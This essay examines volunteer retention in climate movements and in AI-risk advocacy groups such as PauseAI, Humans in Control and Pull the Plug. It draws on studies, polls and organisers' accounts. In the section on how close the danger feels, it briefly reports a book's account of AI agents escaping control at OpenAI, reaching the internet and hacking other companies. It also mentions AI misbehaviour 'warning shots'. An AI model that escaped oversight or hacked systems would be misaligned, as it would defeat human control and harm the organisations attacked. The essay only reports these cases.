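Current members had also been through the disruption of the pandemic, but they said it helped that they were not dealing with other problems at the same time. Some had flexible working hours or no children at home. The pandemic probably ended commitments that were already weak, or that depended on a weekly meeting, more often than it made otherwise content members leave.

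The study may exaggerate how much the pandemic mattered. The former members had to have been gone for at least a year by early 2022, so nearly all of them must have left before the spring of 2021. People who left in 2023 might have said more about strategy and less about the pandemic.

### What a deadline does to volunteers

Climate campaigns often set deadlines. In 2019 Fridays for Future, the school strike movement inspired by the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg, demanded that Germany stop using coal by 2030 and reach net zero emissions by 2035. Governments had agreed to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C, and campaigners often expressed that limit as a number of years left to act.

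A deadline makes success or failure feel close, which may help a group recruit. The six-week study of Israeli protesters also found that people who expected change sooner were more likely to keep going. But a deadline also encourages volunteers to work at a pace they can't sustain, and makes an evening spent on the group's rules for settling arguments seem wasted. When the date passes, volunteers who believed everything depended on meeting it have a reason to give up.

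One current member in Sweden avoided this problem by rejecting the idea that there is a point after which people "might as well let the house burn down." This member believed that action made a difference even if it was "too slow and too little."

The movement has had to adopt this view more widely. In September 2026 the United Nations and the World Meteorological Organization published reports concluding that the 1.5°C limit was out of reach. *UN climate report spells disaster* (shriljh1919, 2026), in the Fridays for Future newsletter, responded that it was now more important than ever to "fight for every fraction of a degree." The argument is sound, since each extra tenth of a degree does more damage. It also gives volunteers a goal that still matters after any deadline passes. But it is less dramatic than a last chance to save the world, and may recruit fewer people.

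It is uncertain whether missed deadlines drive volunteers away. Hopelessness was more common among the Californian volunteers who had left than among those who had stayed, as one would expect if missed deadlines matter. To test this properly, a group would need to compare how many people left before and after a deadline passed. The big climate marches had shrunk long before the 1.5°C goal officially ended in September 2026, so its official end can't have caused most of that decline, although some people may have given up on the goal years earlier.

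### Where did the climate strikers go?

Fridays for Future had its largest day of protest in Germany in September 2019. The table shows how far attendance had fallen five years later, using organizers' counts from Clean Energy Wire's *Massive Fridays for Future climate protests keep pressure on German govt* and AFP's *Tens of thousands rally for climate action in Germany* (2024).

| | September 2019 | September 2024 |
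|---|---|---|
| Participants in Germany | 1.4 million | 75,000 |
| Towns and cities | More than 500 | About 110 |
| Average per place | At most 2,800 | About 680 |

Attendance at protests fell by about 95 percent. Far fewer places held one, and the crowds were much smaller. In Berlin, about 20,000 people marched before the 2021 election, but only 2,000 to 3,000 before the one in February 2025, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*. Deutschlandfunk's *Aufruf zum "Klimastreik"* (2026) reported that the most recent strike, on November 13, 2026, drew tens of thousands of people in about 70 places. Hamburg had 3,000 marchers, and *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* (Böhm, 2026) described turnout there and in Bremen as lower than in the past.

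Most of the 1.4 million were probably sympathizers who marched once or twice and never volunteered, so these numbers should not be read as a retention rate of 5 percent. Van Laer's study of a Belgian climate march found that personal networks and motivation both help determine who turns up. Either can change without anyone formally leaving a group. A former striker called Giulia told Europavox Campus, "When the protests stopped appearing in the news, I stopped going too." She turned to individual habits, such as buying fewer clothes and eating less meat.

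School strikes also lose people because they grow up. Green European Journal's *What Happened to Germany's Climate Movement?* notes that the first strikers are now adults, and a 16-year-old who walked out of class in 2019 was 21 by the 2024 march. The article adds that inflation, immigration and the rise of the far right dominated the 2025 election campaign. Most Germans still saw climate change as a threat, so the movement had lost far more marchers than sympathizers, perhaps because other problems seemed more pressing. Swissinfo's *Taking the pulse* covers a Swiss climate strike that drew about 6,000 people in four cities, again fewer than in previous years. One participant thought that climate change was still among the biggest issues but had got "lost among all the others."

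*Where Are the Climate Protests?* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the human rights group Liberty blames new British laws against protest, including a ban on "cumulative disruption," for silencing the climate movement. Such laws could keep willing people at home, especially those who would be hurt most by a criminal record. But British laws can't explain why lawful marches shrank in Germany and Switzerland.

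Some people who stopped protesting moved to other kinds of climate work. Weinz, in *Die Klimabewegung ist nicht tot*, interviewed five people who used to protest with Fridays for Future and similar groups. One of them, Kathrin Henneberger, became a Green member of parliament in 2021. Weinz was looking for people who had remained active, so the interviews show that people make this move, but not how often. *Structured Attenuation in Climate Activism From 2016 to Early 2026 Amid Repression* (2026) describes a similar pattern across several movements, in which climate activism became less visible after 2020 while lawsuits, local organizing and lobbying continued.

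A group can also last longer than most of its members stay involved. On November 12, 2026, young activists from the American group Sunrise Movement held a sit-in at the office of Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader. *What's Next for the Climate Movement?* (Fisher, 2026) notes that this was almost exactly eight years after the sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office that drew national attention to the group. Someone who was 20 at the first sit-in would have been 28 at the second. To keep staging protests by young people, Sunrise has to replace members as they get older.

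### A group that closed itself

Just Stop Oil, a British group known for throwing soup on a Van Gogh painting, announced in March 2025 that it would end its direct action. In three years, police had arrested its supporters 3,300 times, and 180 of their cases had led to prison, according to Byline Times (2025). The group held a last march in London on April 26.

Just Stop Oil described this as a victory. In a statement reprinted in full in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group said that its first demand, an end to new oil and gas, was now government policy. HASTA's *Just Stop Oil Call It Quits on Chaos* reports that a government spokesman said on the same day that oil and gas had a future "for decades to come." Both statements can be true, because a country that opens no new fields can keep pumping from its existing ones. Neither statement establishes whether the group caused the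 policy.

The group may also have been running out of people who could risk going to prison, which would have given it a good reason to announce a victory while it still could. The activist and academic Marc Hudson argued in *Extinction Rebellion says ‘we quit’* that radical environmental groups rarely last more than a few years, even when their cause is as urgent as ever. He was responding to Extinction Rebellion's announcement that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic. Extinction Rebellion was changing its strategy, not closing, but the change may have left members who had joined for the blockades with less to do.

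When a group closes, its retention rate drops to zero, even if nobody wanted to leave. Suppose 100 people are active in a campaign on its last day. Over the next two years, 40 join other climate groups, 25 return to climate activism after a year off, and 35 stop for good. Only 35 of the 100 have left climate activism, although the group's retention rate is zero. To find its own figures, a movement would have to contact the group's former members after the closure, which is difficult if the group has deleted its records or some of its members are in prison.

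### After the forest was saved

Researchers did follow people in this way after a protest on the Swedish island of Gotland, where campaigners wanted to stop a company from turning the Ojnare forest into a limestone quarry. In the summer of 2012, young environmentalists set up a camp in the forest to support the local protesters. At the end of August, 74 extra police officers arrived with horses and a helicopter, and spent about a week removing people from the path of the machines. Then the company clearing the trees pulled out. The campaign continued in court, and the protesters won. "We saved the forest," one of them says in *I didn't think we could change anything* (Young, 2023).

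For *How collective action produces psychological change and how that change endures* (2018), Vestergren, Drury and Hammar Chiriac interviewed 14 locals and 14 activists who had traveled to the island. They spoke to each person monthly for six months, and again after 18 months. Everyone said the campaign had changed them. The researchers counted 11 kinds of change, such as new friendships, more confidence, different shopping habits and a lower opinion of the police.

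| | First month | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the campaign, visiting activists (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Activity in the campaign, locals | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Kinds of change reported, visiting activists (of 11) | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Kinds of change reported, locals | 8.7 | 7.8 |

The visitors had almost stopped taking part, but most of the changes had lasted. The locals, who still met for walks and campfires in the forest, remained much more active. For 21 of the 28 people, the changes lasted or faded along with their activity in the campaign. One visiting student became a vegan in the camp, was a vegetarian six months later, and after 18 months was eating local meat and had almost nothing to do with the campaign. Another activist, who had gone back to old habits, said they felt disconnected after no longer seeing "the Ojnare-people."

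Vestergren and colleagues conclude that contact with the group sustains the changes. The influence may also run the other way, because people whose outlook had changed most had more reason to keep meeting. The interviews could also have kept the campaign on people's minds, although nobody interviewed them in the 12 months before the final conversation. And a forest is a much easier cause to stay attached to than the climate, because the locals could walk through what they had saved.

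The visitors' low activity scores also overstate how far they withdrew from activism. After 18 months, six of the 14 visitors and 11 of the 14 locals were still involved in other campaigns or issues they had taken up because of Ojnare.

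## What is known about volunteers in AI risk groups?

Some organizers from the climate movement now campaign on AI. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, runs the American group Humans in Control. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, helped start Pull the Plug in Britain. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through central London on December 5, 2026.

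No AI risk group appears to have published a retention rate. Some groups, such as Humans in Control (started in January 2026) and Pull the Plug (started at the end of 2025), are too young to have a useful one. The evidence so far consists of crowd sizes, a few organizers' estimates and what volunteers have written about themselves.

### The groups and what they ask for

PauseAI began in 2023 as an online chat server and had groups in more than 15 countries by mid-2026. Its national chapters share a mission but run their own campaigns, and members sign a code of conduct. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded, has a similar aim but its own leadership and funding.

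| Group | What it wants | What volunteers do |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty that pauses the development of the most advanced AI | Start local groups, protest, write to politicians and meet them |
| PauseAI US | A similar treaty | Meet congressional staff in their home districts, protest |
| Humans in Control | AI safeguards as an issue in the 2028 US election, and later an international agreement | Lead teams, give talks, question candidates |
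| ControlAI | A ban on AI far more capable than people | Sign statements and follow a newsletter, while staff brief politicians |
| Stop AI | A permanent end to the development of such AI | Protest, sometimes by blocking the entrances of AI companies |
| Pull the Plug | Democratic control of AI | Plan protests, make art, recruit, raise money |

These groups ask for such different amounts of effort that their retention rates would be hard to compare even if they published them. Someone can stay on a mailing list for years without doing anything, while Humans in Control looks for volunteers who will give time regularly and take charge of something.

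Pull the Plug also differs from the others in that it campaigns mainly on harm that AI is already doing. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance and damage to the environment. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the founders wanted a popular movement from the start, and the group calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies. People who sign up for a march can tick a box for the kind of work they want to do, such as filming or running an event at their university. The group's *Let People Control AI* also invited people to make placards over a free meal three days before the December march. If Pull the Plug kept records, comparing it with PauseAI could help show whether volunteers stay longer when the danger is already visible.

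### A small core and a growing crowd

The most useful numbers come from Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, who gave them in the first half of 2026 while raising money for the group. About 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, not counting time at events. Perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked.

If each of the 20 had given only three hours a month, they would have contributed 60 hours in total, less than half of a full-time job. Some evidently gave much more, since several had taken on major responsibilities and started local groups.

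Miller hopes to reach 10,000 volunteers who each give about five hours a month. Growing from 100 volunteers to 10,000 takes between six and seven doublings. He put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society at about 20 percent with the staff he had, and about 50 percent with a staff of ten.

Protest crowds have grown quickly. Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only two people, including himself, came to the first protest. In February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI put the turnout at about 300 and Pull the Plug at 500. American protests can still be small. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes one of about two dozen people outside a technology conference.

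| Date | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest | 2 |
| February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London | 300 to 500 |
| September 17, 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About 24 |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| December 5, 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | Hundreds |

The November figure comes from Mills and is more than three times PauseAI's own figure for February, but this growth does not measure retention. If a group draws 300 people to one protest and 1,000 to the next, the second crowd could include all 300 people from the first or only 30 of them.

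Turnout also depends on how hard the organizers work. Miller estimated that PauseAI UK's protests had doubled in size about every seven months, but warned against taking the exact number seriously. He said the February 2025 protest was unusually small because he had been too busy to organize it properly, so the low turnout doesn't mean that volunteers had left.

Joint protests make it even harder to tell which group a protester volunteers for. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organizations, including Humans in Control, the Sunrise Movement and a nurses' union, for a national protest on October 20, 2026. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covers the rally that day outside OpenAI's headquarters. Someone there could have belonged to several of these groups or to none.

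Sign-ups are no better as a measure. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Even if everyone at the November rally was a new supporter, at least 19 in 20 of the new supporters did not attend. Many may only have wanted to add their names, so they had not necessarily lost interest. If the group recorded who joined that fortnight, it could find out in September 2027 how many had become volunteers and stayed.

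### What happens to a newcomer

In its early days, PauseAI had almost no paid staff, and a team of volunteers welcomed new members. Newcomers now get invitations to online meetings, and the more committed can go to training conferences. About 60 volunteers from around the world attended the first conference, in London in June 2025. The second was in Brussels in February 2026.

The German chapter has a set way of starting local groups:

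1. Somebody in a city offers to lead a group, or the chapter finds a leader through people already interested in AI safety.
2. A full-time volunteer who looks after local groups helps to plan the first event.
3. That volunteer travels to the city to hand out flyers and run the event with the local members.
4. The new group joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter offers topics and activities for its meetings.
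5. The chapter tries to make sure that the group could carry on if its leader left.

PauseAI's leaders have written that some local groups or chapters ended when one or two of their main volunteers became busy or moved away. They gave no numbers, but this is one of the few public admissions by an AI risk group that it has lost volunteers.

PauseAI UK has built an online platform, Catalyse, where volunteers can pick a task or start a project and see what they might do next. This should help people who arrive willing to work but find nothing to do, as some former members of Extinction Rebellion did. The platform started in 2026, so it is too new to know whether its users stay longer. The group also credits its social events with keeping people active for months and years. This is plausible, but the group has not published figures to support it.

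A group can also run out of people to onboard new volunteers. PauseAI's leaders wrote in June 2026 that newcomers were arriving faster than the organization could take them in, although some chapters had room. The rush after Coxon's resignation came three months later.

Humans in Control has chosen the "snowflake" structure of Barack Obama's campaigns, in which staff train volunteers to recruit and lead their own teams. It concentrates on states that vote early in the presidential primaries, where volunteers can ask candidates what they would do about AI. It also has a remote program for volunteers elsewhere. Vael Gates founded the group, and Warnow took over as executive director in August 2026 because the work now required someone with more experience of building a movement over several years.

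*Announcing Humans in Control* (2026) says it was "too early to make a definitive assessment" of whether volunteers would stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that could run without much help from staff. The group considered this more important than whether people were willing to take part, which it had already shown by forming teams and giving talks in several states. It thought it was on a good path, but it also listed reasons it might fail, such as growing too slowly to matter in 2028.

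### What volunteers say about the work

A member of PauseAI Australia who works in IT spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician. The email led to a meeting with one of the politician's staff, who began by saying that AI policy was not the politician's department and claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer left "confused and demoralised."

This volunteer carried on and helped to found the Australian chapter, which now tries to spare others the same experience. It gives newcomers sample emails and tells them that contacting the politician at all matters most. An experienced member can come to a newcomer's first meeting, talk it over with them afterward or go in their place. In Tasmania, one volunteer was offered a meeting after sending a single letter, and a director of the chapter attended instead.

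The IT worker still feels unsuited to advocacy and finds success harder to measure than in a day job. Doubts about the outcome are common too. One Australian volunteer initially put the chance of a treaty to pause AI at about 15 percent. Recent events had raised that estimate, but it was still "nowhere near 50%."

Other volunteers have worked full time. One software developer joined PauseAI after watching a talk online in January 2026, and met people with the same worries in person for the first time at the Brussels conference in February. By March the developer had quit work to volunteer full time, and later described the experience as "super rewarding." Maxime Fournes, now the chief executive of PauseAI, volunteered for it full time for two years.

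Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put an astrophysics degree on hold. Rehman believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and says, "I do cry about it a few times a week." A volunteer like her sees the danger as close and can easily imagine it, and she probably finds it harder to stop thinking about it than to stay concerned.

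Leaders sometimes ask for an all-out effort. After Coxon resigned, Fournes published an appeal headed "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything." that asked people to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and policymakers, supporting protests and speaking out. A request for a few days' work is reasonable when the news is unusually favorable. If the group made such requests every month, volunteers would have to either exhaust themselves or ignore them.

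A few people go much further than ordinary volunteers. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports on a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. The article finds that AI safety advocates are less open to drastic measures than their sense of urgency would suggest. That reluctance may help some of them stay involved, since people can keep writing to politicians for much longer than they can fast.

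*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes someone who did step back. This person came to a summer program well connected in the field and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it, but soon burned out. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout. Colleagues talked about AI safety over lunch, housemates worked on AI, and people at social events discussed the same subjects. The person moved back toward a more conventional career and gave up some earlier AI safety work. The case resembles those of the Austrian climate activists who had almost no life outside the movement, but this person was in a program for future professionals, so the case may not apply well to people who volunteer one evening a week.

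Most of the other accounts come from people who were still active, and several appeared under a post asking readers to fund PauseAI. Volunteers who want their group to survive have reason to mention good experiences, such as a friendly welcome, and leave out bad ones, such as dull meetings.

### Volunteers who came for something else

The Tasmanian's stand-in, a maths teacher and founding director of PauseAI Australia, is the organizer who estimated that about half of those who join are less interested in extinction than in other AI issues. PauseAI UK is more willing than the Australian chapter to take up those other issues. It regards job losses and autonomous weapons as serious problems in themselves, and also as a way to lead people toward concern about extinction, because they are easier to picture.

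A group could lose volunteers whether it focuses on extinction or on more immediate concerns. Someone who joined because of a data center may get bored if every conversation returns to extinction, while someone who joined because of extinction may feel that the group has strayed from its purpose. At the February march in London, a person considering a donation to PauseAI complained that its speaker had not mentioned extinction.

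The same marcher questioned PauseAI's claim that, in the discussion that followed, people who had come because of present harms arrived at the idea of a pause by themselves. The marcher remembered tables of about eight people listing their worries, and saw no sign of anyone changing their mind. The organizers had also agreed on the demand for a pause beforehand. Transformer's account of the day was more hopeful, describing early signs that people with different concerns could build a movement together. The marcher's and Transformer's accounts can both be true, because people can march together without agreeing about what matters most.

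The Australian director's estimate also predates the September surge. People who joined after hearing Coxon's warning may be more worried about extinction than earlier recruits were.

### Running out of money

PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 outside the United States in its first three years. In June 2026 its leaders announced that its money would last until October, then reported a donation that should add about two months. PauseAI UK, which costs around £100,000 a year to run, had to look for its own funding because the central organization could pay for it only until the end of June.

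A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the post that announced the October deadline, asked how PauseAI was informing people who spend a lot of time organizing, since they would presumably want to know whether the staff they relied on would still be there in six months. The reply was that the post was part of being open about this, but that the leaders did not want to worry people more than the situation warranted, and that if the money ran out, volunteers would run the organization again, as they had at first. A member of the Australian chapter added that the chapter did not depend on the funding and would continue either way.

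Volunteers can keep a local group going without paid staff. They may find it harder to answer thousands of newcomers in a week or to plan a conference, so a funding gap could affect recruits before it affects established members.

In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that grassroots groups have received far too little money compared with other work on AI safety. Gates thinks a group worried about money can become too cautious to act, and that more funding would be useful within weeks. Gates founded Humans in Control and so knows the problem well, but is not a neutral judge of how much such groups deserve.

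In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore writes that effective altruists would not come to her protests and then dismissed the idea of a pause because the protests were small. She also says that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not looking into the idea. Some sympathizers stay away because protests seem low in status. One supporter of PauseAI US says this makes them feel silly whenever they defend it publicly.

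### Disputes that volunteers have to live with

In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both groups faced questions afterward. PauseAI has a strict nonviolence rule and promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. Even so, an attack like this can make membership awkward to explain to an employer or a parent, but there is no evidence on whether anyone left because of it.

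PauseAI and PauseAI US fell out publicly around early September 2026. In an email to supporters, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. It said people should criticize harmful actions without attacking anyone's character, and that character attacks went against its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore had repeatedly condemned individuals who work at AI companies or associate with them.

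Readers argued about this at length under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Elmore holds that it is wrong to work for companies that may destroy humanity, and that saying so politely won't persuade people who don't want to hear it. Some readers agreed with her, or thought that a harsh critic makes it easier for others to speak up. Others called her attacks unfair and personal, and one who had been a target called them harassment. Several people who disliked her style still thought that PauseAI had gone too far in the other direction, because they saw what people do as good evidence of their character.

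The dispute matters for recruitment, though its overall effect is unclear. One reader had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed it approved of Elmore's approach, and said others felt the same. According to another reader's summary, Elmore believes that publicly criticizing people brings in recruits and donations. The criticism could attract some people and repel others. The volunteer who published the email found the situation "really confusing" for newcomers, who might easily join one organization thinking it was the other.

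PauseAI told American volunteers in its email that it still hoped to work with them. No figures show how many members of PauseAI US switched to another group as a result, carried on as before or stopped volunteering.

PauseAI's leadership has also changed. A later staff list names a different chief executive, organizing director and communications director than an earlier one, but the same software team lead. The founder, Joep Meindertsma, stepped down as chief executive but stayed on the board. During the change, a small paid team replaced a leadership group of about 20 people, and senior volunteers now advise through a council. Some of these volunteers may have welcomed the shorter meetings, and others may have felt less needed.

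## What does the research predict for AI risk groups, and how could it be tested?

No AI risk group has published figures on who leaves, but research on other movements suggests what they might show. An AI catastrophe no longer feels abstract to many people, so volunteers may be less likely than commonly expected to leave because it feels abstract and far away.

### Does the danger still feel far off?

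In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

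Far fewer people rank the issue among their top concerns. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October poll in which 35 percent named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy. At the November election, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI.

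These answers don't show how close the danger feels. Quinnipiac did not ask when people expected it, so someone who expects it in 2060 could still be "very concerned." People may also rank AI below the cost of living because they buy groceries every week, even if they expect a disaster soon.

Recent events have at least made the danger easier to picture. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. In 2024, the heads of AI companies were already suggesting when advanced AI might arrive. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days," which points to the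 early 2030s.

But success can still be far off when the danger is near. A truck driver in Fortune's article, who compared AI to the film *Terminator*, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, thinks many people are similarly afraid of a catastrophe but unable to see what they could do about it.

Expecting a crisis soon may even make success seem less likely. Suppose the physics teacher joins a campaign that she thinks has a 5 percent chance each year of winning an AI treaty. The chance that the treaty comes before the crisis is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰) if she expects the crisis in 20 years, but only about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³) if she expects it in three.

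### Slow fading and sudden exits

Volunteers who think the danger is decades away will probably leave gradually, mostly because they can't see any progress. The best support for this, the Israeli experiment with messages about a growing protest, is weak. Research on climate change suggests that distance alone does not make people do less, so the prediction depends on the lack of visible progress rather than on how far away the danger is.

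If such volunteers left just as fast when their chapter regularly reported real progress, that would count against this prediction. But chapters that make progress may keep volunteers because they have better organizers, so a fair test would be to send progress reports to a random half of the members.

Volunteers who expect a crisis within a few years are more likely to work too hard and then stop suddenly, after a lost campaign or when the expected date passes. Some former members of Extinction Rebellion in Sweden described something like this, though that evidence is weak too. If the prediction is right, these volunteers' hours should start high and then drop sharply, while those of volunteers who expect a long wait should decline slowly. The prediction would be wrong if volunteers who expect a crisis soon worked no more than anyone else, or were no more likely to quit after a defeat than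 in an ordinary month.

This prediction may be wrong. A volunteer who thinks everyone may die within three years may find it hard to justify doing anything else, so she might keep volunteering through exhaustion that would make other people quit.

A group could check both predictions by asking newcomers when they expect a catastrophe, if ever, and then recording how many hours they volunteer. It would need to compare people of similar age and with similar amounts of free time, since students may both expect a catastrophe sooner and have more time to volunteer. It should also use the answers people gave at sign-up, since those who are losing motivation may come to think a catastrophe is further off.

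### When the date passes

Religious movements offer the clearest evidence about failed deadlines, because some have named an exact day. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. Most gave up the belief afterward. A minority decided that they had misunderstood what would happen on that day, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

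The most famous study of the subject is *When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956). It describes a small group that formed around Dorothy Martin, who predicted a great flood for December 21, 1954. According to the book, believers who waited together kept their faith and began looking for converts, while most of those who waited alone gave up. This would fit the evidence that company keeps people involved. However, in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives and concluded that the group had sought converts before the date and soon fell apart after it. The researchers had also interfered in the events they described. The book is therefore poor evidence that a failed prediction strengthens commitment.

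Many Jehovah's Witnesses expected the end of the world in 1975. The organization's yearly counts of active members rose quickly beforehand, fell by about 3 percent between 1976 and 1978, and were rising again by 1980. More members than that probably left, since Witnesses recruit constantly and new members would have replaced some of them.

These cases suggest that a movement loses members when its predicted date passes, but can survive. AI campaigns may lose fewer, because AI forecasts rarely fail on a particular day. A forecast that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026" does not become false on January 1, 2027, and people can argue about whether a given model counts as powerful AI. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2027 at one in three is not proved wrong if none happens.

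Campaigners can also treat a year without catastrophe as extra time. Yudkowsky and colleagues marked the first anniversary of a book predicting human extinction by giving away 1,000 copies, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting." If any volunteers quit after a predicted date passes, they should therefore mainly be those who were nearly certain of it. To test this, a group would have to ask newcomers which year they expect the catastrophe and how sure they are.

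### Headlines, forums, data centers and new laws

Four further predictions concern how people join and what happens once the group gets part of what it wants.

| Prediction | Supporting finding | Strength | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who join after alarming news leave sooner unless they soon meet other members | Willing people in the Dutch petition study changed their minds more often if friends and family did not support the campaign | Moderate for signing a petition, weak for volunteering | Without early contact, they are as active after six months as people whose friends recruited them |
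| Members who take part only online become inactive sooner | Hong Kong students marched again mainly if others in their group had also received the offer | Weak, since few students marched | They stay active as long as similar members who meet in person |
| People who join over present harms leave extinction-only groups first | Canvassers stayed longer when their politics matched the organization's | Moderate, though the canvassers were paid | They stay as long in those groups as in groups that campaign on their own concern |
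| A law that meets some of the group's demands reduces participation even if the danger remains | The Student Peace Union collapsed within a year of the test ban treaty | Weak, since other things changed too | As many people join and no more leave in the six months after the law as in the six months before |

The prediction about alarming news could soon matter a great deal, because Wiblin expects future AI incidents to make people suddenly more worried. *preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of AI misbehavior that falls short of threatening human existence, and argues that almost no one is working out how to prepare for one. Suppose 10,000 people sign up after an incident, and 50 volunteers each welcome four of them a week by phone. The last newcomers would get their call 50 weeks later, when many would have forgotten why they joined. If the volunteers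 made the calls in random order, the group could compare the people it reached in the first week with those reached in the tenth, at no extra cost.

Online membership is harder to study because people choose it. Those who never come to a meeting may live far away, have less time or care less. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and spread the word. They would talk in a private online forum, might be ranked by how many people they had recruited, and could also hold dinners. If members who went to dinners stayed longer than those who only used the forum, the dinners might not be the cause, since sociable people may be more likely both to attend and to stay. A group with several chapters could learn more by comparing how long online members stay in a town where a chapter opens and in similar towns without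 one.

Opposition to data centers is the most likely source of volunteers who join because of present harms. Seven in ten Americans oppose having one near them, and 48 percent strongly oppose it (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Fear of losing work is another source. The share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27 percent (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

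A dispute over a building gives volunteers a place to gather and a decision they can see, much as a nearby military base helped keep peace activists involved. These recruits may therefore be among the most active members until the local council votes, then leave whatever the result. An organizer who wants to keep them would need to offer them another task before the vote.

A new law could satisfy many sympathizers well before it satisfied the groups. About 4 in 10 voters want new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). But the public often wants milder measures than PauseAI or Stop AI does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards.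 If Congress passed only that requirement, people who had joined to get safety standards could reasonably leave, while those who wanted a treaty would still have most of their work to do.

The Israeli experiment gives some reason to expect the opposite, at least if organizers have already described the law as a step toward something larger. An AI group would have to start describing its bill that way while the bill was still in committee, because starting afterward might look like changing its goal.

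### Extinction only, or a broad coalition?

Groups must also decide how many issues to take on. A narrow group talks about extinction and makes one demand, while a broad coalition also campaigns on jobs, surveillance or data centers, and may hope that people who come for these issues will become concerned about extinction too.

Most of this debate concerns recruitment. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests about future superintelligence with heavily qualified demands "can only rally so many people." Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says the climate movement made a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. On the other side, Grace wants Firebell to have a single statement to limit how far its message can drift.

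Even a narrow message needs some explaining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, launched a public advertising campaign in late 2026. rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the campaign's video never defined superintelligence or gave a reason to think it would kill anyone. A commenter thought the video was fine because many people already distrust AI companies.

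A narrow focus could affect retention differently from recruitment. Members of a narrow group joined for much the same reason, so they may argue less about strategy. Such disagreements were more common among the Californian climate volunteers who had left than among those who had stayed. A narrow group is also less likely to change causes the way SANE did when it turned to Vietnam.

A broad coalition can offer more frequent wins, since it may be able to block a data center this year but not stop an AI arms race. It also gives newcomers more kinds of work to choose from. A volunteer who gets discouraged about a treaty can spend a few months on a local campaign without leaving the group.

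An invented example shows why a group's total retention rate can't settle the question:

| | Narrow group | Broad coalition |
|---|---|---|
| People who join | 100 | 300 |
| Still active after a year | 40 (40 percent) | 90 (30 percent) |
| Of those, working on extinction | 40 | 30 (a third) |

The coalition has more than twice as many volunteers left as the narrow group but fewer people working on extinction. It would have more people working on extinction only if more than 44 percent of its remaining volunteers chose that issue (40 ÷ 90).

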